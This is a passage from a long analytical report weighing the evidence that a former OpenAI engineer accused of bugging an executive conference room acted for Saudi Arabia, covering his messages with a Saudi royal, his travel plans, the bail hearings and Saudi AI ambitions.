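In the detention memo of 18 October, prosecutors described frequent messages between Alfozan and a member of the Saudi royal family, preparations for a move to Riyadh, and a Saudi military official who bought plane tickets for Alfozan's wife and son. This evidence came closer to suggesting a customer than the recorders and the chatbot prompts, which did not lead investigators to one.

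Prosecutors wrote all this to persuade a judge that Alfozan would flee, so they needed to show only that he had somewhere to go and people to help him. Ortutay and Marcelo (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*, quote the sentence in which prosecutors mentioned "considerable support from a foreign government". Prosecutors were listing the resources that would let him leave the United States for good, including his pay from a decade in tech and at least two Saudi bank accounts. Reuters' headline, *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing* (2026), could easily be misread to mean that Saudi Arabia had backed the bugging.

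### The messages from a royal

Prosecutors wrote that Alfozan and the royal were in "frequent communication via WhatsApp" throughout 2025 and 2026, according to ABC News. The royal told him about an AI initiative starting in Saudi Arabia and wanted him to join it. In May 2026 the royal wrote, "Saudi needs you more then [sic] the US!" Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement, probably correctly, since "100" is common shorthand for "a hundred per cent". The royal repeatedly tried to recruit him and asked when he planned to leave OpenAI. Alfozan answered that he would stay until his stock vested. He was also looking at other jobs in the kingdom, according to Ortutay and Marcelo.

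In the arguments that reporters described, Alfozan's lawyer, William Pernik, did not dispute the messages but talked about his client's ties to the United States. Alfozan had lived there for 15 years and had a US citizenship interview in November, which Pernik said put him "weeks away from achieving every immigrant's dream". These ties are a reasonable answer to the claim that Alfozan was about to disappear, but they don't explain what he and the royal were discussing. A US passport would also be useful to someone who wanted to work in Riyadh for a few years and then come back.

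If prosecutors meant "throughout 2025" literally, the two were already in touch about six months before Alfozan joined OpenAI, so the royal didn't first seek him out as an OpenAI insider. The royal may have encouraged him to take the job, but prosecutors have not publicly alleged that.

The remark about the shares fits poorly with the idea that Alfozan was carrying out a careful plan. He told the royal that he was staying for the money, and then, if the complaint is right, risked that money by hiding a recorder in the executives' conference room. He may have been confident nobody would catch him. The shares also gave him a private reason to want to know how the company was doing.

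Prosecutors dated the last known exchange to 5 October, the day the camera filmed Alfozan looking behind the television. This is the most suggestive coincidence in the memo, because if he wrote to the royal just after finding the recorder gone, he might have been reporting a problem. But people in frequent contact will often write on an important day by chance. If he and the royal exchanged messages on two days a week, for example, any given day would have a two-in-seven chance of being one of them. The passages that reporters quoted give the date of this exchange but not its content or time of day. Prosecutors were also arguing that Alfozan's conduct could pose a "danger" to national security, so they had a strong reason to quote a message about the recorder if they had found one. They may have held something back to protect the investigation, but the most striking line they quoted was five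 months old and about a job.

In November, prosecutors described his contacts more broadly, citing extensive communications with Saudi government officials in their motion to revoke his release, according to KQED. Those communications could have been with the royal, with the consulate after his arrest, or with officials he was already talking to in the summer. Only the last would be evidence about the recording. His lawyer's reply addressed bail, saying that Alfozan had fully complied with his release conditions and was not a flight risk, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

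### The "Riyadh tasks" note and the one-way tickets

Investigators found a note titled "Riyadh tasks", which Alfozan had last edited on 13 September. The tasks included finding an apartment, finding a job for his wife and getting a Saudi passport for his son. He had also booked one-way tickets for the family's flight on 12 October. Prosecutors acknowledged that he was going on parental leave, but pointed out that he had set no return date.

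The defence replied that Alfozan had bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, and that the couple planned to spend his roughly two months of paternity leave in Saudi Arabia after the birth of their son, a US citizen. His lawyers also said that he often booked one-way flights, according to The Jerusalem Post's *FBI weighs espionage charges against OpenAI engineer over Saudi ties*. Prosecutors could check that claim against his travel history.

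Alfozan can't have bought the tickets to escape an investigation, because there was nothing yet to investigate. But the date of purchase does not rule out a link between the trip and the recorder. If he bought the tickets by about 13 September, he did so while he was asking OpenAI's internal assistant about meeting rooms. If those questions were scouting, he was planning the trip and the recording at the same time. With a flight on 12 October, he would have had about two weeks to record something and collect it before he left. That schedule would fit the self-started account, in which he wanted to arrive in Riyadh with something to offer, but it would also fit if he wanted to learn something about OpenAI for himself before going on leave.

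The note fits a two-month holiday less well than the tickets do, because few people look for a job for their wife in a city where they plan to spend only eight weeks. The passport and the apartment are weaker evidence of a move, since a Saudi father may want a Saudi passport for his son whether or not the family is moving, and a family with a baby might rent an apartment for two months. Pernik told the court that she was willing to come back to the United States on a visitor visa valid until 2033. If that was her only status, she couldn't legally work there, which would be an ordinary reason for the couple to think about moving. The family may have planned to use the leave to prepare for a move after the shares vested.

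The citizenship interview also complicates both sides' arguments. It was set for November, when Alfozan would have been in Saudi Arabia if he had taken his whole leave there, so he would have had to fly back for it or postpone it. If he meant to return for it, he was not planning to disappear in October, but if he was willing to miss it, Pernik's best evidence of his attachment to the United States is much weaker. He may also have booked the flight before he knew the interview date.

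Either way, the note and the tickets are evidence about where Alfozan wanted to live. Employees who steal secrets are often about to change jobs, as Linwei Ding was at Google, so a planned move makes it somewhat more likely that Alfozan wanted the recordings for his next employer. But the items reporters quoted from the note are all domestic. If he had listed a recording or a file to bring, prosecutors would presumably have told the judge.

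### Who paid for the family's flight

Alfozan's wife and son left the United States on 10 October, the day after the FBI arrested him. Reporters disagree about who paid. Ortutay and Marcelo say that a Saudi military official booked and paid for the trip, but later in the same story they refer to "Saudi officials". ABC News mentions the military official in one paragraph and the Saudi government in another. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED, says that the Saudi government allegedly bought a ticket for a flight a few days after the arrest. Lawyers for both sides told the court that she had left sooner. The Jerusalem Post later reported that the government made one booking and the military official made another after the first flight was cancelled.

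These accounts fit together best if there were three bookings.

| Booking | Buyer | Date of flight | Did the family use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco to Riyadh via Istanbul, for all three | Alfozan | 12 October | No |
| To Saudi Arabia, for his wife and son | The Saudi government, prosecutors allege | A few days after the arrest | No |
| Business class, for his wife and son | A Saudi military official | 10 October | Yes |

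Reports also differ on the destination of the last flight. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* gives Saudi Arabia, while The Jerusalem Post gives Qatar. Both may be right, since travelers often change planes in Doha, Qatar's capital.

Alfozan's lawyers said the military official who bought his wife's ticket home is her brother-in-law and used no military funds. Prosecutors can check both claims, and a lawyer would be foolish to invent a relative before a federal judge, so the family tie is probably real. If so, the official bought a ticket for a relative whose husband had just been jailed, which many people would do. She already had a seat on a flight two days later, so the new ticket brought her departure forward very little.

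The unused ticket would be better evidence of state involvement, because the government allegedly paid for it. But this help, like the consulate's offer to fund his bail, came only after the arrest, so it is weak evidence that any official was supporting him before 28 September.

Nothing made public about Alfozan's money points to an earlier payment. He offered almost all his assets for bail, about $1 million in a US investment account. Ten years of Silicon Valley salaries could easily explain that sum. A Saudi citizen with family and business in the kingdom would probably also have bank accounts there. Prosecutors said he could live on the money in those accounts, but they have not publicly alleged that anyone paid him through them. But the FBI would struggle to get records of a Saudi account without Saudi Arabia's help, so the absence of a known payment is only moderately reassuring.

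### The podcast and the venture-capital firm

*OpenAI engineer arrested by FBI for allegedly bugging conference room* (Vartabedian, 2026) describes a September 2026 interview with an Arabic podcast in which Alfozan spoke openly about other Saudi connections. He said he had helped advise Saudi government agencies on technology. He also talked about meeting Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince and then the deputy crown prince, when the prince visited Silicon Valley in 2016.

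Alfozan had wanted guidance on whether to go home. By his account, the prince advised young Saudis in Silicon Valley to improve their skills at leading technology companies first. "You learn from the source", Alfozan said, and then "bring that experience and knowledge back to the homeland".

The prince's advice was ordinary, though it sounds sinister after the arrest. Many governments want their emigrants to come home with better skills. A hidden recorder would instead reveal what executives are planning, but an ambitious man could persuade himself that inside information was a quicker way to be useful at home. The interview therefore gives some support to the account that he acted on his own initiative, because it shows that he saw his career partly as a service to his country. It doesn't show that anyone in Saudi Arabia wanted more from him than his labour.

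Alfozan gave the interview, in which he discussed his government work and his meeting with the Saudi crown prince, in the same month that he allegedly built and planted a recorder. That would also have been odd for a spy acting under direction, because a competent handler would have told him to keep quiet.

Vartabedian reported that Alfozan also appeared as a venture partner at RAED Ventures, an investment firm in Riyadh, alongside Prince Khalid bin Bader Al Saud. Prosecutors have not named the royal in the memo, and the family is so large that a shared firm would be a poor basis for guessing that Prince Khalid sent the WhatsApp messages. The RAED connection does show that Alfozan mixed with royalty through his work. Frequent messages from a royal would be much less surprising for someone who had worked in Riyadh's investment business than for most engineers at OpenAI.

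### Recruiting an engineer and tasking a spy

The royal kept asking Alfozan when he would leave OpenAI, as a recruiter would. An intelligence officer usually wants a source to stay in his job, at least while there is something left to learn, and gives him tasks such as finding out when a model will be ready or who is coming to a meeting. Someone who valued Alfozan mainly for his access to OpenAI's secrets would have had good reason to tell him to stay.

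That counts against the directed account, but someone can offer a man a job and also want information from him. A future employer might hint that a new recruit should bring something useful with him, and a job can be a reward for information, just as cash can. Intelligence officers also begin with flattery and patriotism, so a message like "Saudi needs you more" would suit them as well as a recruiter. Prosecutors would need something more specific to show that the job offer had become an assignment, such as a question about OpenAI's unreleased models, or a better offer if he could bring inside information. They have not made public any request for recordings or any payment for them.

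Most of the Saudi material would look much the same if Alfozan were an ordinary emigrant thinking of going home. He would have Saudi bank accounts, friends who wanted to hire him, a list of things to do in Riyadh and relatives who helped in an emergency. He would also have good reason to wait for his shares. Saudi Arabia is trying to build an AI industry, so it would be unusual for a Saudi engineer at OpenAI to get no job offers from home.

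The messages make the encouraged account more plausible than it was before the memo, because the royal was in touch with Alfozan well before 28 September and offered him a job. Prosecutors would have less trouble with the timing here than they had in Ding's case. But they would have to show that the royal was acting for the government, or that the AI initiative belonged to it, and that Alfozan made the recording with one of them in mind. So far they have publicly shown very little about whether the royal wanted OpenAI's secrets.

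## How the court weighed the Saudi connection

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse considered Alfozan's ties to Saudi Arabia twice. On 19 October he kept Alfozan in jail, largely because he feared that the Saudi government would help Alfozan disappear, but on 24 November he ordered Alfozan's release. Neither ruling settles who wanted the recordings, because Tse only had to decide whether Alfozan would return for trial.

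### What a bail hearing decides

Under the Bail Reform Act of 1984, a federal judge may detain a defendant before trial only if no release conditions would reasonably assure that he returns to court and that other people are safe. Prosecutors can argue either that he will flee, which they must show is more likely true than not, or that he is dangerous, which requires "clear and convincing" evidence. That second standard is much higher, though still lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

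The judge considers the charge, the defendant's money, family and record, and the strength of the case. Federal courts in California treat the strength of the case as the least important factor because the defendant hasn't had a trial yet. The ordinary rules of evidence don't apply, so prosecutors can summarise a WhatsApp conversation without calling a witness to explain it.

In the detention memo, prosecutors called the matter "a concern for the national security of the United States", Al-Monitor reported, and warned that more charges might follow. Despite this apparent appeal to danger, they needed to win on flight risk, and did, because the Act allows detention hearings on grounds of danger mainly for violent crimes, terrorism and serious drug offences, a list that does not include interception.

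### The hearing of 19 October

At the hour-long hearing, prosecutors said Alfozan had the means to flee, citing a $385,000 salary and a $2.2 million profit-sharing package at OpenAI, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of WIRED's report. They pointed to his messages with the royal and his family's flights as signs that he had somewhere to go.

Prosecutors did not commit to a motive in the memo. They wrote, in a passage quoted by Al-Monitor, that Alfozan might have wanted to "enrich himself", to aid a foreign government, "or both", and that his conduct was criminal in any case. That is legally correct, but it means they had not ruled out a purely private motive when they asked to hold him partly on national-security grounds.

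Authorities also said they had found parts for recording devices at his home, and photos on his phone of other OpenAI monitors and another conference room. His lawyer, William Pernik, said Alfozan had bought the electronics for hobby projects around the house, one of which was upgrading his cat's smart litter box. That could explain the parts, but not the photos. Pernik also said there was no evidence that Alfozan had spied for Saudi Arabia, and described the conference room as "an open room where anybody could work in", which the complaint contradicts.

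The defence asked for home confinement, secured by the roughly $1 million in Alfozan's investment account. His lawyers said his wife planned to return to California as soon as the next day. They also had a letter from the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offering to cover the entire bond.

The letter seems to have done more harm than good. "Even if I set it at $10 million?" Tse asked, according to The Jerusalem Post. "I find that problematic. Seems like a blank check." He said he would rather see Alfozan's relatives put up assets.

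A bond works because somebody loses money if the defendant flees. If Saudi Arabia paid and Alfozan then flew to Riyadh, the government losing the money might be happy to have him back. Under the Bail Reform Act, judges must refuse security that, because of its source, won't reasonably assure that the defendant appears. The United States also has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia, so Tse was right to worry that "once he leaves the case is over".

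He had the same worry about Alfozan's own savings. Ortutay and Marcelo reported that he asked whether the Saudi government would reimburse Alfozan for a forfeited bond. This is harder for a defendant to answer, because offering a larger bond doesn't help if a wealthy state might refund it.

Tse also questioned whether Alfozan was an "asset" for the kingdom. Intelligence officers use that word for their sources, but an OpenAI engineer would also be an asset in the ordinary sense to any country trying to build an AI industry. The Saudi government would have a reason to want him home in either case, so Tse didn't need to decide which sense applied to refuse bail.

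### Reading the consulate's letter

Consulates routinely help citizens arrested abroad, usually by visiting them and finding them lawyers. Offering to pay an unlimited bond goes well beyond that. But Saudi Arabia has put up large sums before for citizens in American jails, including some who had no apparent value to an intelligence service.

In 2020 the Saudi government posted a $500,000 bond in Tulsa, Oklahoma, for Omar Ba-Abbad, an Uber driver charged with murder. Prosecutors argued that he had no personal incentive to come to court because the money wasn't his. The judge agreed and sent him back to jail, according to *Murder Suspect Back In Jail After Saudi Arabian Government Posts Bond* (Blanchette, 2020). Tse raised nearly the same objection six years later, though the Tulsa case didn't involve any hint of spying.

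The kingdom had earlier put up $2 million in Missouri for Ziyad Abid, a former student accused of hiring his roommate to kill a bar owner. A judge there also refused to release him, but the reason was that Abid had lost his student visa and no amount of money could guarantee that the US government wouldn't deport him before trial, according to the Associated Press's *Saudi man denied bond after $2M posted by govt*.

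An Oregon case shows why American judges might worry that a Saudi defendant will flee. In 2017, a Saudi student charged over a fatal hit-and-run in Portland cut off his ankle monitor shortly before his trial and returned to Saudi Arabia. The Saudi consulate had helped pay his bail.

These are only a few cases, and they may have drawn attention because the sums were so large. Still, if Saudi Arabia will pay $2 million in bail for a student in Missouri, its offer to pay bail for an engineer in San Francisco is weak evidence that he worked for the Saudi government. The lack of a ceiling isn't very suspicious either. Tse had not set a bond when the consulate wrote its letter, so the consulate had no figure to include.

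If Saudi officials had directed the recording, they would have had an extra reason to want Alfozan out of jail, since a defendant facing prison may decide to cooperate with prosecutors. But they would also have had a reason to avoid helping him openly, because a signed letter to a federal court promising to pay whatever it took was bound to make people suspect the kingdom. They might have preferred to pass the money quietly through a relative. The letter is good evidence that Saudi Arabia wanted Alfozan free, but almost no evidence of whether it knew of the recorder beforehand.

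### The release order of 24 November

Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November. Defendants in federal felony cases don't plead to a complaint, so prosecutors must have filed a formal charge by then, normally a grand jury indictment. In mid-November another of his lawyers, David Rizk, asked Tse to reconsider bail.

Tse saw no imminent risk of flight and ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with Alfozan responsible for half and three old friends for the rest. Alfozan would have to wear an ankle monitor, live at his home in Millbrae, south of San Francisco, and stay in Northern California, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), a Chinese account of CNBC's report.

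"There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said at the hearing, according to the Deccan Chronicle. The words "right now" suggest that he was talking about the charge in front of him and leaving room for another. The Jerusalem Post reported that Tse had cited insufficient evidence that Alfozan was spying for the Saudi government, which makes the ruling sound like a verdict on the espionage theory. In the Deccan Chronicle's narrower account, which comes from the New York Times, Tse reasoned that a case limited to interception did not justify keeping Alfozan in jail.

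### What changed in five weeks

The biggest change to the bail package was whose money was at risk. In October the defence offered nearly all of Alfozan's savings, with the Saudi government supporting him. In November he put up about half as much, and three friends risked the rest. Saudi Arabia could in theory repay the friends too, but Alfozan would be risking their money on the chance that it did. Many people who would willingly forfeit their own savings would hesitate to do that.

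The prosecutors' case for a Saudi link also seemed to have stalled. Rizk said they had admitted having no new evidence of trade-secret theft. According to Bot Mutiny, that admission also covered the "speculation" that Alfozan was an unregistered Saudi agent. In October, prosecutors had asked Tse to take seriously the charges that might follow. None had followed by late November, and such a warning carries less weight the longer no charges come.

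Alfozan still had the same relatives, royal friend and reasons to prefer Riyadh to an American prison. Prosecutors made this point when they challenged the release, writing that he had as little incentive to stay as when Tse first detained him, according to KQED. This is a fair criticism of the ruling, at least if the October decision was right.

The reported admission is more useful for the espionage question than the release. It is moderate evidence against the directed account, because prosecutors wanted to keep Alfozan in jail and had been reading his messages for over a month. They might still have held back classified intelligence, since showing it in court can reveal how the government got it. The admission is much weaker evidence against the self-started account.

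Defendants in espionage cases can get bail. In 2019 a Seattle magistrate ordered the release, with GPS monitoring, of Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager charged as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors appealed, which put the order on hold, Courthouse News reported. District Judge Edward Chen then released him on a $50,000 bond after he and his family gave up their passports. Abouammo had known for years that he was under investigation and had "not taken any steps to flee", Chen said, according to The New Arab. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. Chen evidently considered flight risk separately from the alleged spying, and a release order in Alfozan's case does not exonerate him either.

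### The attempt to send him back to jail

Prosecutors moved to revoke Alfozan's release on 25 November. A district judge need not defer to the magistrate on such a motion and can reverse the release order quickly. Michael Cazares, another defendant in the Northern District of California, lost his release nine days after a magistrate granted it and was kept in custody in the meantime, according to *United States v. Magdaleno* (2020). Alfozan left jail around Thanksgiving and was free when the motion was due to be heard on the afternoon of 3 December. His trial is set for 20 January 2027.

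The motion makes far more serious allegations than the complaint did. Focal News reported that investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, the last from September 2026. At least one involved representatives of a foreign government, and many included discussions that may contain trade secrets. Investigators also found AI-generated transcripts, which Alfozan had allegedly sorted by date and content. Prosecutors wrote that the evidence "strongly suggests" he recorded many meetings that he neither attended nor had authority to attend.

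Prosecutors had already made other new claims before Tse ruled. They said Alfozan uploaded files to Dropbox, an online storage service, and photographed confidential files, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026). All this is hard to reconcile with their statement that they had found no new evidence of trade-secret theft. They may have found some of it after making that statement, or the two sides may disagree about what counts, since a recording that "may" contain a trade secret is not yet proof that anyone stole one.

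If the allegations are true, the recorder behind the television was a late part of a longer project. It was used for only two days, so it is unlikely to have produced dozens of recordings. Alfozan presumably made them another way, perhaps with an earlier device or a phone. The transcripts also make idle curiosity a less likely explanation, though an employee planning his own start-up would want a searchable archive as much as a ministry would.

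The dates matter more. If the recordings began before the room searches in August, any Saudi request that prompted the project must also have come before them. The royal's message in May might have come before or after the first recording.

Prosecutors also said that Alfozan used WhatsApp to communicate with representatives of Saudi Arabia's Ministry of Communications and Information Technology. The ministry is part of the state, which may not be true of the royal, so these contacts strengthen the case for Saudi involvement. But Alfozan had said openly that he helped advise Saudi agencies on technology, and that work would naturally involve contact with officials. In the passages that Focal News describes, prosecutors mentioned the contacts alongside the recordings but did not say that any official requested or received a recording.

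The Dropbox account could help answer that question. Dropbox is an American company, so the FBI can get its records with a warrant. If Alfozan shared a folder of transcripts with somebody in Riyadh, the company's logs may well show it.

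## Evidence of motive: Saudi Arabia's AI plans and its dealings with OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Abdullah Alswaha, Saudi Arabia's minister of communications and information technology, on 9 September 2026, nineteen days before OpenAI thinks someone hid the recorder in its conference room. Prosecutors say Alfozan used WhatsApp to communicate with representatives of Alswaha's ministry. The minister wanted to discuss running AI models in Saudi data centres, so his government had a practical reason to want to know what OpenAI's executives said when he wasn't there. That motive makes state involvement believable, but it is weak evidence of it, because Saudi Arabia would have had the same motive whether or not Alfozan was involved with the recorder.

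### What Saudi Arabia is building

Saudi Arabia is pursuing most of its AI plans through a company called Humain. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's $900 billion sovereign wealth fund, set up the company in May 2025. Humain wants 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034, measured by the electricity its data centres can draw. The 2030 target is about four times the 467 megawatts that all the data centres in the kingdom had in early 2026.

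The state has paid for most of Humain's growth, but the PIF now wants its companies to rely on it less. Humain is preparing to list its shares in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029, and it hopes to raise $2.5 billion from investors for new data centres. It still borrows from state lenders. In November 2026 the National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend it up to $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Up to $293 million of that is for chips drawing about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million is for power connections that could supply a gigawatt, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). The connections could therefore supply about forty times as much power as the chips will draw. Humain will need very large customers, and OpenAI is one of the few companies that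 could use a gigawatt.

Nexithon Technologies also says that Aramco, the state oil company, has a 49 per cent stake in Humain, while The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) describes Humain as owned by the PIF. The Saudi state controls both Aramco and the PIF, so Humain would count as a foreign instrumentality under US espionage law either way.

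Humain buys its best chips from American companies. In May 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, said that Humain planned up to 500 megawatts of data centres over five years, starting with a supercomputer of 18,000 chips. That November, Humain announced a three-year plan for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips or related hardware, spread across Saudi Arabia and the United States. On 22 October 2026, EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reported that the next expansion would be about 27,000 chips, less than 5 per cent of the 600,000. Humain did not say whether these chips counted towards its earlier targets.

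Fifty of those 84 megawatts would go to an unnamed American customer, if the parties reach a final agreement. Under this deal, Humain would mainly rent computing to foreign developers of AI models. *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (Martin, 2026) reports that another Saudi company, DataVolt, is building a $1 billion data centre at NEOM, a planned city on the Red Sea, to sell computing abroad.

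Humain has models too, including ALLaM, the Arabic-language model behind its chatbot. On 11 November it promised to make an open-weight model with three trillion parameters, supposedly the world's largest, available in the kingdom in December, according to Alhamawi (2026), in *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a company can offer one without having trained it. Even if Humain trained this one, the number of parameters is a poor guide to a model's ability. Saudi Arabia's strengths in AI are money and energy, and it doesn't lead in research.

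### What Washington allows

The US government restricts exports of the most advanced chips, so Humain can't simply order as many as it can afford. In November 2025, Saudi Arabia and the United States signed a strategic AI partnership that covers advanced chips, data centres and joint research, according to *Saudi Arabia, US forge AI strategic partnership* (Gad, 2025). That month, the US Commerce Department also allowed Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), got the same allowance.

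In 2026 Washington moved the Emirates into a favoured export category called A:5, which lets G42 buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027. Saudi Arabia did not have that status in September. Mohammed Soliman, an analyst at the advisory firm McLarty Associates, told Hancock that Humain was bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement.

Alswaha has sought American goodwill in person. In January 2026 he discussed AI policy with David Sacks, a White House adviser, according to MCIT's *Communications Minister Discusses Expanding Cooperation on AI Policy and Technological Innovation* (2026), a page on his ministry's website. MCIT's *Communications Minister Meets US OSTP Director to Discuss Tech Cooperation* (2026) records that he met Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, in Riyadh a month later. But in July he was seeking AI partnerships with Chinese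 officials and companies, according to MCIT's *Communications Minister Meets with Chinese Government Officials and Leading Technology Companies* (2026). The Chinese meetings give Washington another reason to worry about where American secrets might go from Riyadh, but they don't make it more likely that Saudi Arabia bugged OpenAI.

### Which initiative did the royal mean?

The royal who messaged Alfozan wanted him to join an AI initiative starting in Saudi Arabia. Humain is the obvious candidate because it is new, large and short of people who have built AI systems at a leading company. But Humain was already a year old when the royal wrote "Saudi needs you more" in May 2026, so it fits the description best if the royal first raised the job in 2025.

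Some of Humain's newer projects fit 2026 better. The company said its planned $10 billion venture-capital fund might launch by the end of that year, and it has set up another vehicle, Humain Limitless, to back AI companies in the kingdom. Alfozan had been a venture partner in Riyadh, so he would have suited either. Humain also plans a learning platform, HUMAIN+, for 2027.

These matches are all guesses, and a private start-up run by friends of the royal would fit the messages just as well. The difference would matter to any charge of economic espionage, because Humain belongs to the state and a private start-up would not. Prosecutors have read the messages, so they presumably know which it was.

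### What OpenAI has done with Saudi Arabia

The public record of OpenAI's dealings with the Saudi state is thin. It consists mainly of two meetings, both between Altman and Alswaha.

Alswaha and Altman met in the United States in October 2025 to discuss "inference centers", data centres that run finished models for users, according to MCIT's *Minister of Communications Meets with OpenAI CEO to Strengthen Partnerships* (2025). They met a second time on 9 September 2026, the second day of Alswaha's visit to California, according to the date in Al-Kinani's *Saudi Arabia steps up Silicon Valley push to build AI ecosystem* (2026). Senior OpenAI executives joined them to discuss advanced models, using Humain's computing to deploy models on a large scale, and applications for the kingdom's priority sectors, according to Alriyadh Daily's *Communications Minister Strengthens Saudi Arabia’s AI Partnerships,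 Expands Computing Infrastructure*.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *Alswaha Strengthens Saudi Arabia’s AI Partnerships, Expands Computing Infrastructure* repeats the same words because both newspapers printed the Saudi government's account, so they count as one source. A government has reason to make its minister's meetings sound important, but it would be odd for a ministry to invent a meeting with someone as prominent as Altman. The account mentions discussions but no contract, investment or product.

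Some apparent deals between OpenAI and Saudi Arabia do not involve the company. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Ministry of Communications, DCO, and AMD Launch OpenAI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the ministry, the chipmaker AMD and the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, launched an "open ecosystem" of free software tools and training for AI developers. The headline mistakenly runs "open" and "AI" together. The American customer for Humain's Nvidia chips is unnamed, so it can't be counted as OpenAI.

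The September meeting is hard to interpret because it took place during Alfozan's searches for meeting rooms, which ran from about mid-August to 16 September. The meeting can't have prompted searches that started three weeks earlier, but planning for a minister's visit might have. If Saudi officials were preparing in August to negotiate with Altman, that would have been a natural time to ask a friendly engineer for help.

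It was also a natural time for innocent contact. Alfozan said he had advised Saudi agencies on technology, and a ministry planning a visit to Silicon Valley might well message the Saudis it knew there. A defence lawyer could suggest that he asked which rooms could hold six people, and where outside partners met, because he was helping with the visit. OpenAI could easily check that explanation, and it would not account for the last week of searches or the recorder.

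### The contrast with Abu Dhabi

OpenAI is much closer to the UAE than to Saudi Arabia. The UAE's president received Altman in September 2025, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *UAE President receives OpenAI CEO* (2025). On 5 October 2026, the day Alfozan went back to look behind the television, reporters, including Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*, revealed that OpenAI was negotiating a $30 billion funding round with MGX and the American fund manager BlackRock. Emirati funds had discussed investing a combined total of up to $10 billion, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to 凤凰网's *报道：OpenAI正与阿联酋基金、贝莱德洽谈300亿美元融资轮* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report. The Chinese account names several other investors, none of them Saudi.

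*OpenAI Has $11 Billion Secured* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI had secured that sum by the end of October and that UAE-based investors were expected to anchor the round. On 2 November Altman was in Abu Dhabi to see four agreements signed (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). Under one, officials use OpenAI's models to check permit applications against government rules. Under another, the sovereign investor Mubadala will use them to look for investments. The state oil company, ADNOC, will deploy OpenAI's agents across its operations (Al-Monitor, 2026, *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push*).

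| | Saudi Arabia | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|
| Announced meetings with Altman | Communications minister, October 2025 and September 2026 | President, September 2025; Abu Dhabi's crown prince, November 2026 |
| Outcome | Talks about models, computing and applications | Four signed agreements in November 2026 |
| Role in OpenAI's autumn 2026 funding round | None reported | Up to $10 billion under discussion |
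| Access to advanced US chips | Needs licences | No licence needed for G42 until 2027 |

One could argue from this table that Saudi Arabia had more reason to spy than the Emirates did. Investors and large customers can ask OpenAI about its plans and expect some answers, while an outsider gets meetings but few answers. Saudi officials would also have wanted to know what Abu Dhabi was getting from OpenAI.

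But the contrast also shows that a Gulf state can get close to OpenAI just by spending money. Saudi Arabia has plenty of money, even if the PIF has become more careful with it. Humain could offer OpenAI cheap computing, or the PIF could offer to invest, and either would be entitled to a good deal of information before signing a deal.

### What the executives' talk could be worth

Saudi Arabia buys chips and models and wants to rent out computing, so the most useful thing its officials could learn from OpenAI's executives is how badly OpenAI wanted a deal. Suppose Humain offered OpenAI 200 megawatts and Altman said he would think about it. If Humain learned that his executives had privately agreed they were desperate for capacity, it could hold out for a high price, but it could end the talks if it learned they were only talking to Riyadh to get better terms from Abu Dhabi.

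Humain's loan of up to $293 million for 25 megawatts of chips comes to nearly $12 million a megawatt. At that rate, filling the gigawatt of planned power connections would cost nearly $12 billion. Information that improved the terms by 1 per cent would be worth more than $100 million, while a home-made recorder costs almost nothing.

Information about OpenAI's technical direction would be useful too. A company that orders chips a year ahead has to guess what its customers will want to run on them. If OpenAI's executives said that their next models would need a different kind of hardware, Humain could change its order before committing billions. Executives who brief government officials might also reveal what Washington was planning on exports, which could help Saudi negotiators decide whether to press for A:5 status now or wait.

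Talk of this kind wouldn't teach Humain to build a leading model, which takes code, data and experienced researchers. Someone who wanted Saudi Arabia to catch up in research would have done better to steal documents, or to hire engineers, as the royal was openly trying to do. A recorder in an executive conference room would suit a commercial negotiator better than a research laboratory, and it would suit an investor at least as well as a negotiator. OpenAI was raising $30 billion at a price it had set itself, so anyone thinking of buying shares would have liked to know whether its executives thought the price was fair.

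Prosecutors now allege that Alfozan had dozens of recordings, at least one of them involving representatives of a foreign government. Knowing which government could give us a clue about who the recordings were for. A recording of Emirati representatives might have shown Saudi officials a rival's terms. If the representatives were Saudi, officials there already knew what their own side had said, so the recording would have been most useful for what the executives said after the visitors left.

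### Testing the argument from motive

The argument that Saudi Arabia was behind the recorder because it had a motive goes roughly like this:

1. Saudi Arabia wants to be a major power in AI.
2. It depends on foreign companies such as OpenAI to get there.
3. OpenAI's executives say things in private that would help it.
4. It could not learn enough of those things lawfully.
5. The likely gain was worth the risk of getting caught.
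6. So Saudi officials probably had Alfozan record the executives.

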